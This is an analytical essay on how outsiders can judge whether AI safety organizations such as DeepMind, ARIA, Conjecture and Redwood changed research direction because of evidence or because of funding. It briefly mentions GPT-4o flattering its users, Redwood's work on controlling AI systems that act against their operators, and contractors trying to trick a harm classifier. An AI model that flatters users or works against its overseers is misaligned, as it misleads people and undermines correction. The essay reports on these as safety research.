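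The December explanation is weaker on what would have led the team to continue. It lists the beliefs behind the argument, including that research should pay off within about ten years, and acknowledges that full reverse-engineering might succeed with more time and investment, but it names no result that would have kept the team on its old goal. The evidence is also narrower than the decision, since the SAE experiments tested one family of methods. A team could have dropped SAEs and looked for another route to full understanding.

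### Did other researchers find the same?

The closest check on the March experiment is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers in four difficult settings: little data, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE classifiers did better than standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

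The paper also shows how much SAE results depend on the methods they are compared with. In one comparison, SAE classifiers used a whole passage while the standard classifiers used only its last token (a word or part of a word), and the SAEs did better on 19.6 per cent of datasets. That fell to 8.7 per cent when the researchers gave a standard method the whole passage too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that positive and negative results for SAEs need not contradict each other, since the studies used different baselines and different ways of reading the activations.

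Kantamneni and colleagues' paper has five authors, two of whom, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also signed the March post. The paper reports a broader experiment, but because of this overlap it can't count as independent confirmation.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is a later and more independent study. None of its six authors lists Google DeepMind as an employer, and they report no funding beyond their own institutions. They first built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, so that they could check an SAE's dictionary against those directions. In the more realistic version of this test, all four types of SAE accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7–9 per cent of the true directions, and the best found 43 per cent.

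The researchers then compared normal SAEs with constrained ones on real language models, holding some components of the constrained SAEs at or near random values. The constrained SAEs scored about as well as the normal ones on how easy their latents are to describe (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and editing a model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72). Severe constraints made more difference, and with a completely random dictionary, one type of SAE accounted for 58 per cent of the variation instead of 85.

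These results support the DeepMind team's complaint that it had learned little from the usual scores. They came too late to influence the team's decision. Korznikov and colleagues describe them as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm." *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites further evidence of problems from Wu and co-authors, who found that SAEs steered a model's behaviour less well than prompting did.

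*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations, and that researchers should repair the sparse approach instead of abandoning it for probes. The DeepMind team's stated reason therefore seems to be true, but a team with the same negative results could reasonably have kept working on the sparse approach.

### Researchers who stayed

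Several researchers looked at much the same record and defended continued work on interpretability. One of them, Christopher Potts of Stanford University, conceded in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that he still had no success story to point to in AI safety. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part in finding or fixing the problem.

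Potts would still invest in it for the long term. He expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial, and he points out that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end. Google DeepMind thanks him, among others, for influencing its thinking, so he and the team disagree less about the evidence than about how long to wait.

David Bau, who runs an academic laboratory, disagrees with the team about the purpose of research. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares practical interpretability to eyeglass making in seventeenth-century Venice, which was valuable but would not have led anyone to look for Jupiter's moons. Galileo found them because he was curious about the sky. If understanding thought is worth pursuing for its own sake, a poor score at detecting harmful prompts is a weak reason to stop pursuing it.

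Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, made a personal case for full reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding, but he sees progress on weaker ones. His team trains new models with few internal connections and can explain some of their simple behaviours with about half a dozen components. A 2022 study of an ordinary model needed more than two dozen much larger components.

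These researchers have their own interests, since their careers depend on the field, but their disagreement still matters. The evidence left several sensible courses, so it can't fully explain the pivot. Something else helped the DeepMind team choose among them. The team's stated goals and its wish for results within ten years could have influenced the choice, and so could its employer.

### When the funder is an employer

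The DeepMind team had no outside grant at stake, but if Google had cut the team's computing time for SAEs or offered new posts for practical work, that would still have counted as a change in funding or staffing.

The Google DeepMind team asks whether it argues for practical work because it needs to prove itself useful to Google. It answers that it doesn't, and that it has a lot of autonomy to pursue what it thinks best in the long term. Almost any company team would say the same, so the answer has a likelihood ratio close to one. The team also names people outside AI companies who had argued for a broadly similar approach, such as Buck Shlegeris and Stephen Casper. Readers can check this, and it shows that people can reach the team's view without a salary from Google, though it doesn't show how the team reached it.

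The new work is closer to Google's products. For example, the team searched training records of the model Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour, and some of its findings went into the model's safety report. This choice of subject doesn't favour either explanation much, because a company might well prefer such work to better dictionaries, but a researcher who worries about powerful AI would also want to study the most capable model available.

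If Google's management had always preferred useful results, that preference would not explain the timing either, since something else must have changed in 2025. But the preference could have reduced how much bad news the team needed before it changed direction. Gao also works for an AI company, OpenAI, and reached the opposite conclusion. The comparison is only partial, because he is one person and OpenAI may want different things from its researchers.

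The public record shows no change in the team's budget or staffing that would account for the pivot, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders would probably not have seen such a change. For the March decision, the published reasoning seems perhaps four times as likely if evidence was the cause as if money was. For the broader change in December, a factor of two is more reasonable, though both figures are judgements.

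### What published reasons can't show

People keep collecting arguments for a decision after they have made it. In December, Google DeepMind wrote that "we now think the strongest argument is that our new approach seems impactful." That may well be the strongest argument now, but success with the new approach can't have been the original reason for trying it. An outsider trying to learn why an organization pivoted should look for the earliest available explanation, even if a later one is more persuasive. Even that explanation is usually written after the decision, by people who already know what they need to justify.

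Authors also choose reasons to suit their readers. In the December document, the team invites other interpretability researchers to take up the same approach. The team says that access to Google's models, training data and computing power affects which projects it picks, and that it largely left such considerations out because it wanted its advice to apply elsewhere. That is sensible when writing for outsiders, but it means the document gives only some of the reasons behind the team's own choices.

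Comparing what an organization tells different audiences can help. If Larkfield tells researchers that interpretability has stalled, and in the same month tells the donor who pays for interpretability that the work is going well, at least one of those accounts should be checked. This comparison is not always possible because grant applications are often private.

Organizations that publish almost nothing are the hardest to judge. They may have too few staff to write up failures, or a contract may forbid them to discuss the work. Failed experiments are also awkward to publish. Smith and colleagues released theirs as a collection of notes because they didn't think the material would make a good paper. A commenter who thanked Nanda for writing the December document added that "most people pivot quietly."

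A missing explanation is weaker evidence of funding-driven drift when few organizations publish explanations. In the made-up example used earlier, 60 per cent of evidence-driven pivots and 20 per cent of funding-driven ones come with an account of what failed. An account is therefore missing for 40 per cent of evidence-driven pivots and 80 per cent of funding-driven ones, which makes its absence twice as likely after a funding-driven pivot. If the shares were 15 and 5 per cent instead, a published account would be as strong a sign of an evidence-driven pivot as before, but the likelihoods of a missing account would be 85 and 95 per cent, which is almost no evidence either way. If most AI safety organizations do pivot quietly, an outsider who finds no explanation should barely change the starting estimate.

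## What does the timing of grants, contracts and investment show?

Outsiders who distrust an organization's explanation for a pivot tend to check its grant dates, because the organization can write its explanation at any time but has much less control over when a grant is dated. A large grant awarded two months before the announcement may have caused the pivot, but the award date is only one of five dates that matter, and the most useful ones are usually private.

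### Five dates

A timeline for a pivot should record when the evidence became available, when the organization and funder began talking, when the organization decided to change direction, when the funder awarded the money, and when the organization announced the change.

Larkfield's timeline might run like this. Its experiments fail in March, the government agency first gets in touch in May, the director decides to change direction in June, the agency awards the contract in September, and Larkfield announces the change in October. This order favours the explanation that evidence drove the pivot, because the experiments failed two months before anyone discussed funding.

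If the agency instead first got in touch in January, Larkfield's staff ran their experiments knowing that better-paid work was available, and they may have given up on a disappointing result sooner than they otherwise would have. The dates of the experiments, the award and the announcement are the same in both versions, so an outsider who knows only those dates can't tell which version happened.

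The announcement is public, and most awards eventually become public too. The evidence is public if the organization publishes it, although staff often know a result for months before the paper appears. The start of funding talks and the decision to change direction are rarely recorded publicly, but an outsider can sometimes narrow down when they happened. A laboratory can't easily discuss a government programme before the agency has told anyone about it, and a director who advertises posts for the new work has probably already decided.

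### Reading the records

Many large funders list their grants online. The date beside a grant may be the day the funder approved, paid or published it, and these dates can be months apart.

American nonprofits report their finances on Form 990, a yearly tax return that anyone can read. They may remove donors' names from the public copy, so a grant is often easier to find in the funder's return than in the recipient's. The return is due four and a half months after the financial year ends, and a nonprofit can get a six-month extension by asking. A grant from January 2024 may therefore not appear until November 2025. Anyone who judges a pivot soon after it is announced is probably looking at finances from an earlier year.

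Yearly income totals can also mislead. American accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to count an unconditional three-year grant as income in the year the funder promises it. A laboratory that receives $3 million to spend evenly over three years can report $3 million in the first year and nothing in the next two. If it changes direction in the second year, its accounts will seem to show a financial crisis, although it has as much to spend as it did the year before.

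British companies have up to nine months after their financial year ends to file accounts with Companies House, the public register, but they must report newly issued shares within a month. An outsider can therefore learn that a company has raised money well before learning how badly it needed the money. Government contracts usually appear in separate databases, so anyone studying an organization with both contracts and investors, such as the model-testing group Apollo Research, needs both sets of records.

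Some public lists leave out dates. One ARIA page lists 22 projects on the mathematical theory that its Safeguarded AI programme needs. It marks 15 as active and seven as closed, but gives no dates or reasons, so readers can't tell whether a closed project finished on schedule or lost its funding halfway.

### Why the order doesn't settle the cause

Funding that comes before a pivot may not have caused it, because funders read the same papers as the people they fund. If several groups report in spring that interpretability has stalled, a funder may offer money for testing in summer, and Larkfield may switch to testing in autumn. The funder may only have responded to the spring results faster than Larkfield, which might have switched without the money.

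Money can also come first by coincidence, particularly at an organization that receives many grants. Suppose grants arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance that at least one arrives in the t years before a given date is

1 − e^(−rt)

A laboratory that gets three grants a year has a 63 per cent chance of having received one in the four months before any pivot, even if the pivot has nothing to do with money. For a laboratory that gets one grant every two years, the chance is 15 per cent. If 80 per cent of funding-driven pivots come within four months after a grant (an invented figure), finding such a grant multiplies the odds that money drove the pivot by about 1.3 at the first laboratory and about 5 at the second. A grant two months before an announcement is therefore almost no evidence of a funding-driven pivot at the first laboratory, but fairly strong evidence at the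 second.

This calculation gives every grant equal weight, but a grant restricted to the new subject is much stronger evidence of funding-driven drift than general support that the laboratory could have spent on the old one. The calculation is also valid only if grants and evidence arrive independently, and they don't when a funder has reacted to the evidence.

A pivot that comes before a grant may still be driven by funding, because organizations can anticipate some grants. In August 2024, ARIA (2024) asked for "very lightweight" expressions of interest from people who might join or found a nonprofit to do the machine-learning work in its programme. It opened the competition for the main £18 million award in June 2025. A group that took up the subject in September 2024 might have done so for the money, even though it could not apply for the award until nine months later.

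The same thing could have happened again a year later. In November 2025, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said his leading idea for demonstrating the programme's tools was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works. The resulting call for cybersecurity proposals opened on 18 May 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), with awards of up to £3.5 million per team. Researchers who followed the programme had almost six months to become interested in cybersecurity before they could apply.

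An outsider should therefore compare the date of the pivot with the first public sign that money was coming. If the pivot came first, anticipation of the money is a much less likely explanation, although a funder may have talked to the organization privately.

Grant dates do little to explain why some organizations changed direction. Redwood Research kept the same main funder across its pivots, and MIRI had reserves to draw on, so in neither case did a new direction clearly follow a new funder.

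### ARIA's cancelled competition

ARIA's decision to cancel the £18 million competition is unusually well documented, and it shows how one event can have different timelines for a funder and an applicant. The agency and a team bidding for the money saw the same advances in AI, but only the agency knew how it would respond.

| Date | For ARIA | For a bidding team |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Over about a year, across four or five model releases | The same releases |
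| Funding talks begin | None needed: ARIA already had its £59 million budget | As early as August 2024 |
| Decision | Shortly before 1 October 2025 | Usually private |
| Money awarded | ARIA moved the £18 million to other work in the programme | Small grants to prepare a bid, then nothing |
| Public explanation | 28 November 2025 | Often none |

The evidence has no single date, because Dalrymple pointed to a trend over the previous 12 months in an interview that ARIA published. Much of that period had passed when the agency opened the competition on 25 June. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI and "assuming no slowdown". So the agency already expected ordinary AI progress to contribute to those improvements. ARIA was still encouraging latecomers in August, when it offered to discuss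 their ideas if they sent a three-page proposal by the 17th.

This sequence doesn't make the stated reason suspect, because people often watch evidence accumulate for months and act when a deadline forces them to. But it does mean an outsider will find that only some of the evidence came before the decision, as is probably usual.

ARIA stopped the competition before proposals were due, but its public explanation came about eight weeks after the deadline. The call had promised applicants a result on 17 November (or in December, according to another passage), so anyone who mistook the date of the explanation for the date of the decision would get the false impression that ARIA had read the proposals and disliked them.

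Funding is a poor explanation for ARIA's own change, because the programme's budget stayed the same. In its revised plan of May 2026, ARIA reported moving the £18 million to tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs about software and other systems. This change comes close to meeting the definition of an evidence-driven pivot. ARIA also gave a second reason for it. It had hoped for an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against mathematical safety guarantees, but had come to think this consensus was unlikely to arrive in time.

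The agency then redirected the programme's work on practical applications of these ideas, mainly towards cybersecurity. ARIA said that progress in AI had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk models, which can help attackers as well as defenders, might not become openly available. Few organizations name a failed assumption so plainly. Staffing may also have influenced the change. ARIA's incoming chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had led an American military research programme on software with mathematical proofs of security. Her predecessor approved the cancellation of the £18 million competition, so her arrival hardly explains that decision. It could have made cybersecurity a more natural next choice, though Dalrymple gave other reasons, including faster feedback and the growing number of people capable of sophisticated cyberattacks.

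Each team bidding for ARIA's £18 million had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. When ARIA cancelled, those promises lapsed too, so the prospective organization lost at least £21.6 million. ARIA had also encouraged bidders to collect letters from people who would take jobs at the new organization if the money came through. None of this would appear as a loss in a grant database, which records only awards that were made. If one of the bidders changed direction that winter, an outsider searching the records would find no change in its funding.

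The teams working on applications had a similar but less severe experience. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that Oxford researchers would lead two major projects in the programme and that nine teams in all would work in this area. ARIA later dropped its planned second round of funding for this work, but it let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. It then put £22 million into eight new cybersecurity projects.

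One of the earlier teams, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people about medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA's programme page still describes the team as working on that problem with industrial partners. ARIA's reasons don't imply that the models were bad or that supply chains had become harder to study. If a team in this position took up cybersecurity, it could repeat ARIA's argument about AI progress word for word in its application, whether it believed the argument or only needed the next grant.

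None of the funded teams seems to have published its own account of the change, but comparing them with researchers in the same specialities who never had ARIA money could help explain it. If those researchers moved to cybersecurity at a similar rate in 2026, the advances in AI would be a better explanation than the grants, whereas the reverse would be true if mainly ARIA's teams moved.

### When FTX collapsed

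ARIA's evidence and funding changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. The collapse of FTX was closer to a change in funding without new evidence. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had become an important source of AI safety funding earlier that year, and that funding disappeared within days.

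A safety group that changed direction only because it lost FTX's money is a clear case of funding-driven drift, since the failure of a cryptocurrency exchange is not evidence about whether interpretability works or regulation can succeed.

The best way to use FTX's collapse as evidence would be to compare groups that lost money with groups that didn't. Suppose 20 of 50 safety groups had relied on FTX funding, and six of those 20 (30 per cent) changed direction in the following year, as did six of the other 30 (20 per cent). If the groups were otherwise alike, the loss of money would account for about two of the six changes among the FTX-funded groups, and the other four would have happened anyway.

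The comparison group is essential because OpenAI released ChatGPT, one of the field's largest surprises about AI, on 30 November, only 19 days after the bankruptcy caused the largest sudden loss of funding in the field's history. Every group saw ChatGPT's release, including those that FTX had never funded, so comparing many groups could separate the effects of the two events in a way that studying a single group's history can't.

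Ought, the nonprofit that created Elicit, had received a grant from the FTX Future Fund towards building it. Ought worked on Elicit both before and after FTX collapsed. The main change came ten months after the collapse, when Ought spun Elicit off as a company. This changed how the work was funded but not the research direction. Even the spin-off may have had little to do with FTX, since ChatGPT had also made investors much keener on products built on language models.

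Conjecture, a London AI safety company, had Bankman-Fried among its investors and changed its research direction. Its first research programme ran from March to November 2022, and its second began that November.

On the dates alone, Conjecture looks like a case of drift and Ought doesn't, but the two had different things to lose. A grantee may be waiting for its next instalment, or may worry that the bankruptcy administrators will demand back what it has already spent. A company that has sold shares normally keeps the investor's money but loses the chance of more. The collapse therefore gave Conjecture much more reason to worry about its next fundraising round than about that month's salaries.

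### Conjecture's move to cognitive emulation

Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capitalists and other private investors, and much of its early research was mechanistic interpretability. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023) announced a new primary direction, building AI systems that reason roughly as people do and stay within limits their makers can predict. The company argued that this was a much simpler goal than building a fully general AI with the right aims, and a useful step towards it. At the time, most other developers were racing to make their systems as powerful and general as possible.

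That explanation is about strategy, and it is hard to date because other developers had been racing for years. A dated failure in Conjecture's own interpretability work would be more useful, but the public signs are mixed. The company had admitted in a retrospective that it made mistakes, and a sympathetic outside researcher recalled that it was unhappy with the speed and quality of one large project and had switched to research sprints of about two weeks. But some of Conjecture's interpretability results were attracting other people to the field just as the company was moving away from it. The same researcher said that some of the short projects, including one on the sparse methods that later became sparse autoencoders, had led several independent researchers to change direction and take up the subject.

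Anonymous critics published a long critique of Conjecture in 2023. They judged most of its public research low quality and doubted that cognitive emulation was tractable. They also found the new direction hard to assess because Conjecture was withholding details under its policy on dangerous information. Conjecture had told them that it was much more excited about the new work than the old. It complained in its published reply that the critique read like a hit piece, and at least one reader agreed.

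The two sides also disagree about what Conjecture told its investors, which bears on the timeline. The critics, citing confidential sources, said the company had pitched investors a much more product-focused plan than it described to safety donors. The sympathetic researcher heard from current and former staff that every investor knew about the company's safety aims. He acknowledged that he couldn't tell which account was right, and an outsider can't either. If the critics' sources were right, the 2022 talks with investors may already have committed Conjecture to building something it could sell, months before the new research direction existed. But if the staff were right, the investors had funded safety research with products on the side and had no obvious reason to want a pivot.

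An immediate shortage of money is a weaker explanation. Conjecture had at least 22 employees by 2023. If each cost $200,000 a year including computing (a guess), $10 million would support that many people for a little over two years. Most of them had joined only during 2022, so in November 2022 the company probably had enough money left for well over a year. The new programme wasn't an obvious way to save money either, since even the critics thought it would take huge amounts of effort and talent.

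But cognitive emulation was easier to sell than interpretability. By the critics' estimate, about a third of the staff were working on products by 2023, and the company had released a speech transcription program. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a later, undated page, describes the research direction much like a product, offering language models trained for specific, predictable tasks and ways to automate "real workflows". A business customer would want those features, and so would a safety researcher who prefers AI systems with narrow, predictable abilities.

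Conjecture's dates therefore barely change the starting estimate. For a venture-funded company, the chance that funding drove a pivot starts somewhat above one in three, because its investors expect a return. Conjecture raised its investment before the pivot, but a young venture-funded company will almost always have raised money before it changes direction. The FTX collapse and ChatGPT's release both came in the month that fits the pivot, so the timing doesn't favor either as the cause. It would help most to know when someone at Conjecture first proposed cognitive emulation and whether investors were present.

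The company still seems to be pursuing the same direction. Its website presented cognitive emulation in August 2026, and Built In's *Conjecture*, an undated company profile, lists 17 employees and describes partnerships with large businesses. Conjecture may also have been one of the teams that ARIA disappointed. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program*, part of a database that gathers grants from many funders, has two entries for ARIA money under the title "Cognitive Emulation: Our Path to Safeguarded AI", with no amounts. The entries are dated January 2024, seven months before ARIA asked for expressions of interest, and April 2025, when ARIA had only just opened the first round of applications, so neither is likely to be the real date of an award.

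ARIA excluded for-profit companies, so if Conjecture did prepare a bid, it would have had to set up a separate nonprofit to receive the £18 million. It would then have lost the prospect of that money when ARIA cancelled the competition in the autumn of 2025. Cognitive emulation was more than two years old when the competition opened, and it was still on the company's website almost a year after the cancellation, so this direction at least didn't appear and disappear with the prospect of ARIA's money.

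## What do departures and hiring show?

The people who did the old work usually know more about a pivot than any grant database shows. They saw the results before outsiders did, and once they leave, they no longer depend on the organization's funder. But the loss of half the interpretability team, for example, is consistent with both an evidence-driven pivot and funding-driven drift. To tell which it was, an outsider needs to know who left, when, and what they did next.

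### Four kinds of departure

After a pivot, some researchers leave and continue the old work elsewhere. Suppose Larkfield moves from interpretability to testing, and three of its interpretability researchers leave to continue that work at a university. They had seen the same bad results as the director and still thought the subject was worth their time, and somebody was willing to fund it. Their choice counts against any claim that the results were decisive, but it's only mild evidence that money caused the pivot, because people who have spent years on a subject tend to stay with it whatever their employer does.

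Other researchers leave because they too have given up on the old work. Suppose the three from Larkfield retrain in AI policy, and one of them writes that interpretability was going nowhere. That would be better evidence of low tractability than Larkfield's own announcement, because the testing contract no longer pays their salaries. The evidence is stronger if the new job pays less, since a researcher who leaves interpretability for a product team at twice the salary may have given up on the subject or may just have wanted the money.

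Layoffs often follow a pivot, whatever caused it, because the organization no longer needs some of its staff's skills. How it uses the saved salaries is better evidence of the cause. If Larkfield dismisses four interpretability researchers and uses the contract to hire six testers, the layoffs fit a pivot made for the contract. If it dismisses four, replaces nobody and has two years of runway, it is giving up work it could have afforded, which money doesn't easily explain. If it has only three months of runway, money is the obvious explanation for the layoffs, though perhaps not for the choice of what to cut.

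Departures can also cause a pivot. If an AI company hires the two people who led Larkfield's interpretability work, the other ten may turn to testing because that is what they know how to do. This is funding-driven drift too, since a loss of staff caused it. An outsider can't learn from it whether interpretability works in general. The director could still truthfully say that the work had become less tractable at Larkfield, because a year of effort brings less progress without the two best people.

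### Which came first?

Departures that cause a pivot can look the same from outside as departures that follow one. In both cases, an organization's interpretability researchers, for example, leave and it starts doing other work. To tell the two apart, an outsider needs to know whether the researchers resigned before or after the director decided to change direction.

Departures that come before a pivot may not be its underlying cause. Suppose Larkfield's two leading interpretability researchers resign in April, the director decides on testing in June, and Larkfield announces the change in October. If the two resigned because the March experiments had failed, the evidence drove the pivot by prompting them to leave, and the director took longer to accept it. Or the director may have told them in February that a change was likely, in which case they were reacting to a decision that was already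 partly made.

An outsider can sometimes use job advertisements and professional profiles to narrow down the dates of departures and hires. Research papers are less useful because they often come out long after the work, and an author may still be listed under a former employer. The best source is usually a former employee willing to say when they first heard that the old work might end.

### How hiring can change an agenda without a decision

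An organization's research can also change without anyone deciding to change it. AI companies hire away people with certain skills, training programmes supply people with others, and managers assign work that their current staff can do.

Suppose Larkfield starts with eight interpretability researchers and four testers. Each year 30 per cent of the interpretability researchers and 10 per cent of the testers leave, because AI companies bid harder for the first group. Larkfield fills every vacancy, but only a quarter of the good applicants know interpretability. If I is the number of interpretability researchers this year, the number next year is

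0.7I + 0.25 × [0.3I + 0.1(12 − I)] = 0.75I + 0.3

The number of interpretability researchers falls from eight to about six after one year, five after two and four after three. By then two thirds of the staff are testers. If nothing else changes, the number eventually settles at about one. Larkfield's budget and the evidence about interpretability stay the same throughout. At some point the director will probably announce that Larkfield is now a testing laboratory, and may well give reasons, but the change will already have happened.

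The pay gap behind this can be large. In March 2023, anonymous critics of Redwood Research estimated that an early- or mid-career research engineer could earn $150,000–250,000 a year there and $200,000–500,000 at an AI company. A doctoral student nearby earned $40,000–50,000. These figures are more than three years old, but they show that a nonprofit was at risk of losing staff to AI companies even when it paid several times what a university did.

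Training programmes influence an organization's research in a different way, because they teach whatever their organizers think is important at the time. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (recorded around mid-2025), Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt describe a three-week machine-learning course that Redwood ran for about 40 people in December 2021. Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, thinks that many of them, perhaps most, now work on AI safety. Greenblatt came to help teach the course and became one of Redwood's main researchers. The group now called METR, which measures what AI models can do, found that Redwood's programmes were its largest single source of staff. By spring 2023, three of METR's employees and two people on trial there had come from those programmes.

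Redwood's next programme taught mechanistic interpretability to a few dozen junior researchers in the winter of 2022–23, while its leaders were losing confidence in the subject. People trained in a subject keep looking for jobs in it after their teachers have moved on, so such a programme can push other organizations towards a direction its own organizers have given up.

The leaders' own skills matter too. Shlegeris says he wanted to work on interpretability in 2021 partly because he thought he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, which seemed to suit the subject. He now thinks this was a poor way to choose, because that talent turned out not to be the most useful one for the work.

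### Redwood Research, 2021–2023

Redwood changed direction twice in about two years, and its staff roughly tripled and then shrank below its original size. The numbers below come from Shlegeris and Greenblatt, except the March 2023 figure, which comes from the anonymous critics.

| When | Main research | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Adversarial training | Six or seven |
| Early 2022 | Adversarial training and interpretability | About twice as many technical staff |
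| Mid-2022 | The same | About 20, including interns |
| March 2023 | Moving away from interpretability | 10 researchers, including people on trial |
| Late 2023 | A new agenda | Four full-time |
| Mid-2025 | The new agenda and related work | 12 full-time |

#### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, people search for inputs that make a system fail, and its developers then train it on those failures. Redwood's system combined a language model that continued snippets of fan fiction with a classifier meant to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors tried to trick the classifier, using software that showed which words affected its output.

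Redwood wanted a system that, as far as its staff could tell, never produced text describing an injury. In September 2022 they wrote that they "fell well short of that target", because they still found failures when they sampled prompts and continuations at random. The classifier was somewhat more robust than one trained with standard methods, but far from perfect.

The first public version of the results was too positive. Its critics included Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder. Redwood then published an apology and a more cautious account. Shlegeris says the exaggeration happened partly because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for recruits, wanted to become the obvious place for safety researchers to work, and felt pressure to look strong. Competition for staff can therefore distort the published results that an outsider would use to judge whether a pivot followed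 the evidence.

Redwood split its staff between adversarial training and interpretability in late 2021, when its leaders thought the adversarial training project was going well, so a failure of that project doesn't explain the move to interpretability. (Shlegeris now calls the leaders' judgement premature.) Anthropic had shown them promising interpretability results that it had not yet published, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised Redwood, thought the plan was reasonable.

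Money also helped Redwood move into interpretability. Redwood planned to double its technical staff every six months, partly because so much funding and talent seemed available. With a fixed staff of six, its leaders would have had to drop some of the old work to start the new. The move therefore seems to have needed both encouraging evidence and money for expansion, so neither definition clearly applies.

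#### Losing confidence in interpretability

During 2022, Redwood developed causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of how a neural network performs a task. The method replaces the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, then measures how much of the network's performance remains. If the explanation is good, most of the performance should remain. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Redwood applied the method to several explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, and the scores were unimpressive.

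Greenblatt was meanwhile studying how very small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He picked the question because the choice matters a lot to the model's performance, whereas he thought other researchers tended to pick behaviours that were easy to explain. He found a huge number of small rules, adjustments to those rules, and further adjustments on top. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model. Most of this work was never published.

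In December 2022, during a week's break in Redwood's interpretability programme, Shlegeris wondered whether the subject deserved so much of the organization's effort. He and his colleagues went through the problems that interpretability was supposed to solve, and for most of them found an easier approach that didn't require a detailed explanation of the network. They spent much of 2023 looking for another direction, and settled on studying how to use AI systems safely even if the systems are working against the people who run them.

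This account does well on the tests for published reasoning. It names results that came before the decision, and the people giving it criticize their own work harshly. Greenblatt attributes many of the mistakes to their "just generically not being very good researchers", which leaves open whether interpretability was intractable in general or only for them. But they recorded the account more than two years after the decision, when they could compare the old agenda with a more successful one.

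#### Who left, and why

Redwood's departures mostly followed its loss of confidence, so they don't look like the cause of the pivot. Some of the people who left had been especially keen on interpretability. Shlegeris doesn't say whether they continued it elsewhere, but their later papers would show this. Everyone working on adversarial training also left, mainly because that project wasn't going well. Some of the decline in staff came from temporary contracts ending.

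Shlegeris recalls that several people left after Redwood became more pessimistic about interpretability, and that the decision was usually partly theirs and partly his. He sometimes told people how they could try to make the job work, but added that he wasn't optimistic. Outsiders will have trouble classifying such departures as either resignations or layoffs.

Later departures had another cause. After finishing the first paper on the new agenda, Redwood's leaders seriously considered closing the organization and taking jobs at AI companies, where they thought they could put the ideas into practice. When employees asked about job security, the leaders could not honestly say their jobs were secure. One of the last remaining researchers went to Anthropic, leaving only Shlegeris and Greenblatt doing research for a time.

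#### The anonymous critique and Redwood's reply

The 2023 critique came from the same anonymous group that later criticized Conjecture. The critics praised Redwood for being willing to abandon an approach that wasn't achieving enough, and said many other organizations, especially academic laboratories, get stuck on a mediocre agenda. But they called at least two of Redwood's pivots unnecessarily disruptive, because several people lost their jobs each time. They thought experienced machine-learning researchers could have spotted the problems before Redwood hired so many people. They also thought the failure of adversarial training was predictable, because similar efforts elsewhere had been failing for almost a decade.

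Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, disagreed that the failure was predictable. He replied that almost any ambitious project that fails can look doomed afterwards, and that people had told him not to attempt some of his own most successful work. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had taken too long to see that its methods weren't working. On one later version of the project, it spent several months reaching a decision that he thought should have taken one or two.

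Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, agreed that growing too quickly had been its most important mistake. He said Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, had warned him about it several times. He rejected the claim that Redwood hadn't understood earlier research on adversarial training, and said its staff had reviewed the literature and consulted experts.

The critics' anonymity limits how much readers can rely on their critique. *against anonymous hit pieces*, a response to the critics' series, concedes that anonymity can protect whistleblowers but argues that people have a right to face their accusers and that anonymous attacks on an organization's competence are open to abuse. Redwood's own leaders have confirmed the rapid hiring, the departures and the disappointing results, so these central facts don't depend on trusting the critics. The critics' account of the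 working culture is harder to assess because it rests mostly on confidential conversations.

#### Was it the money?

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was Redwood's main funder throughout, so Redwood didn't change subject to please a new donor. By March 2023 Open Philanthropy had given Redwood about $20 million in two grants, part of which paid for an office that Redwood shared with other organizations.

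Redwood's funding was not completely stable, though. The FTX Future Fund had awarded Redwood $6.6 million that it never paid, about as much as the critics thought Redwood was spending on its own research and operations from its 2022 grant. Shlegeris had his doubts in the classroom only a month after FTX collapsed. An outsider in early 2023 could have seen the lost award and the shrinking staff, but not Greenblatt's unpublished experiments, and might reasonably have concluded that Redwood was short of money. The loss may have made a smaller organization more attractive, but it doesn't explain why the leaders lost confidence in interpretability in particular. They give research reasons for that.

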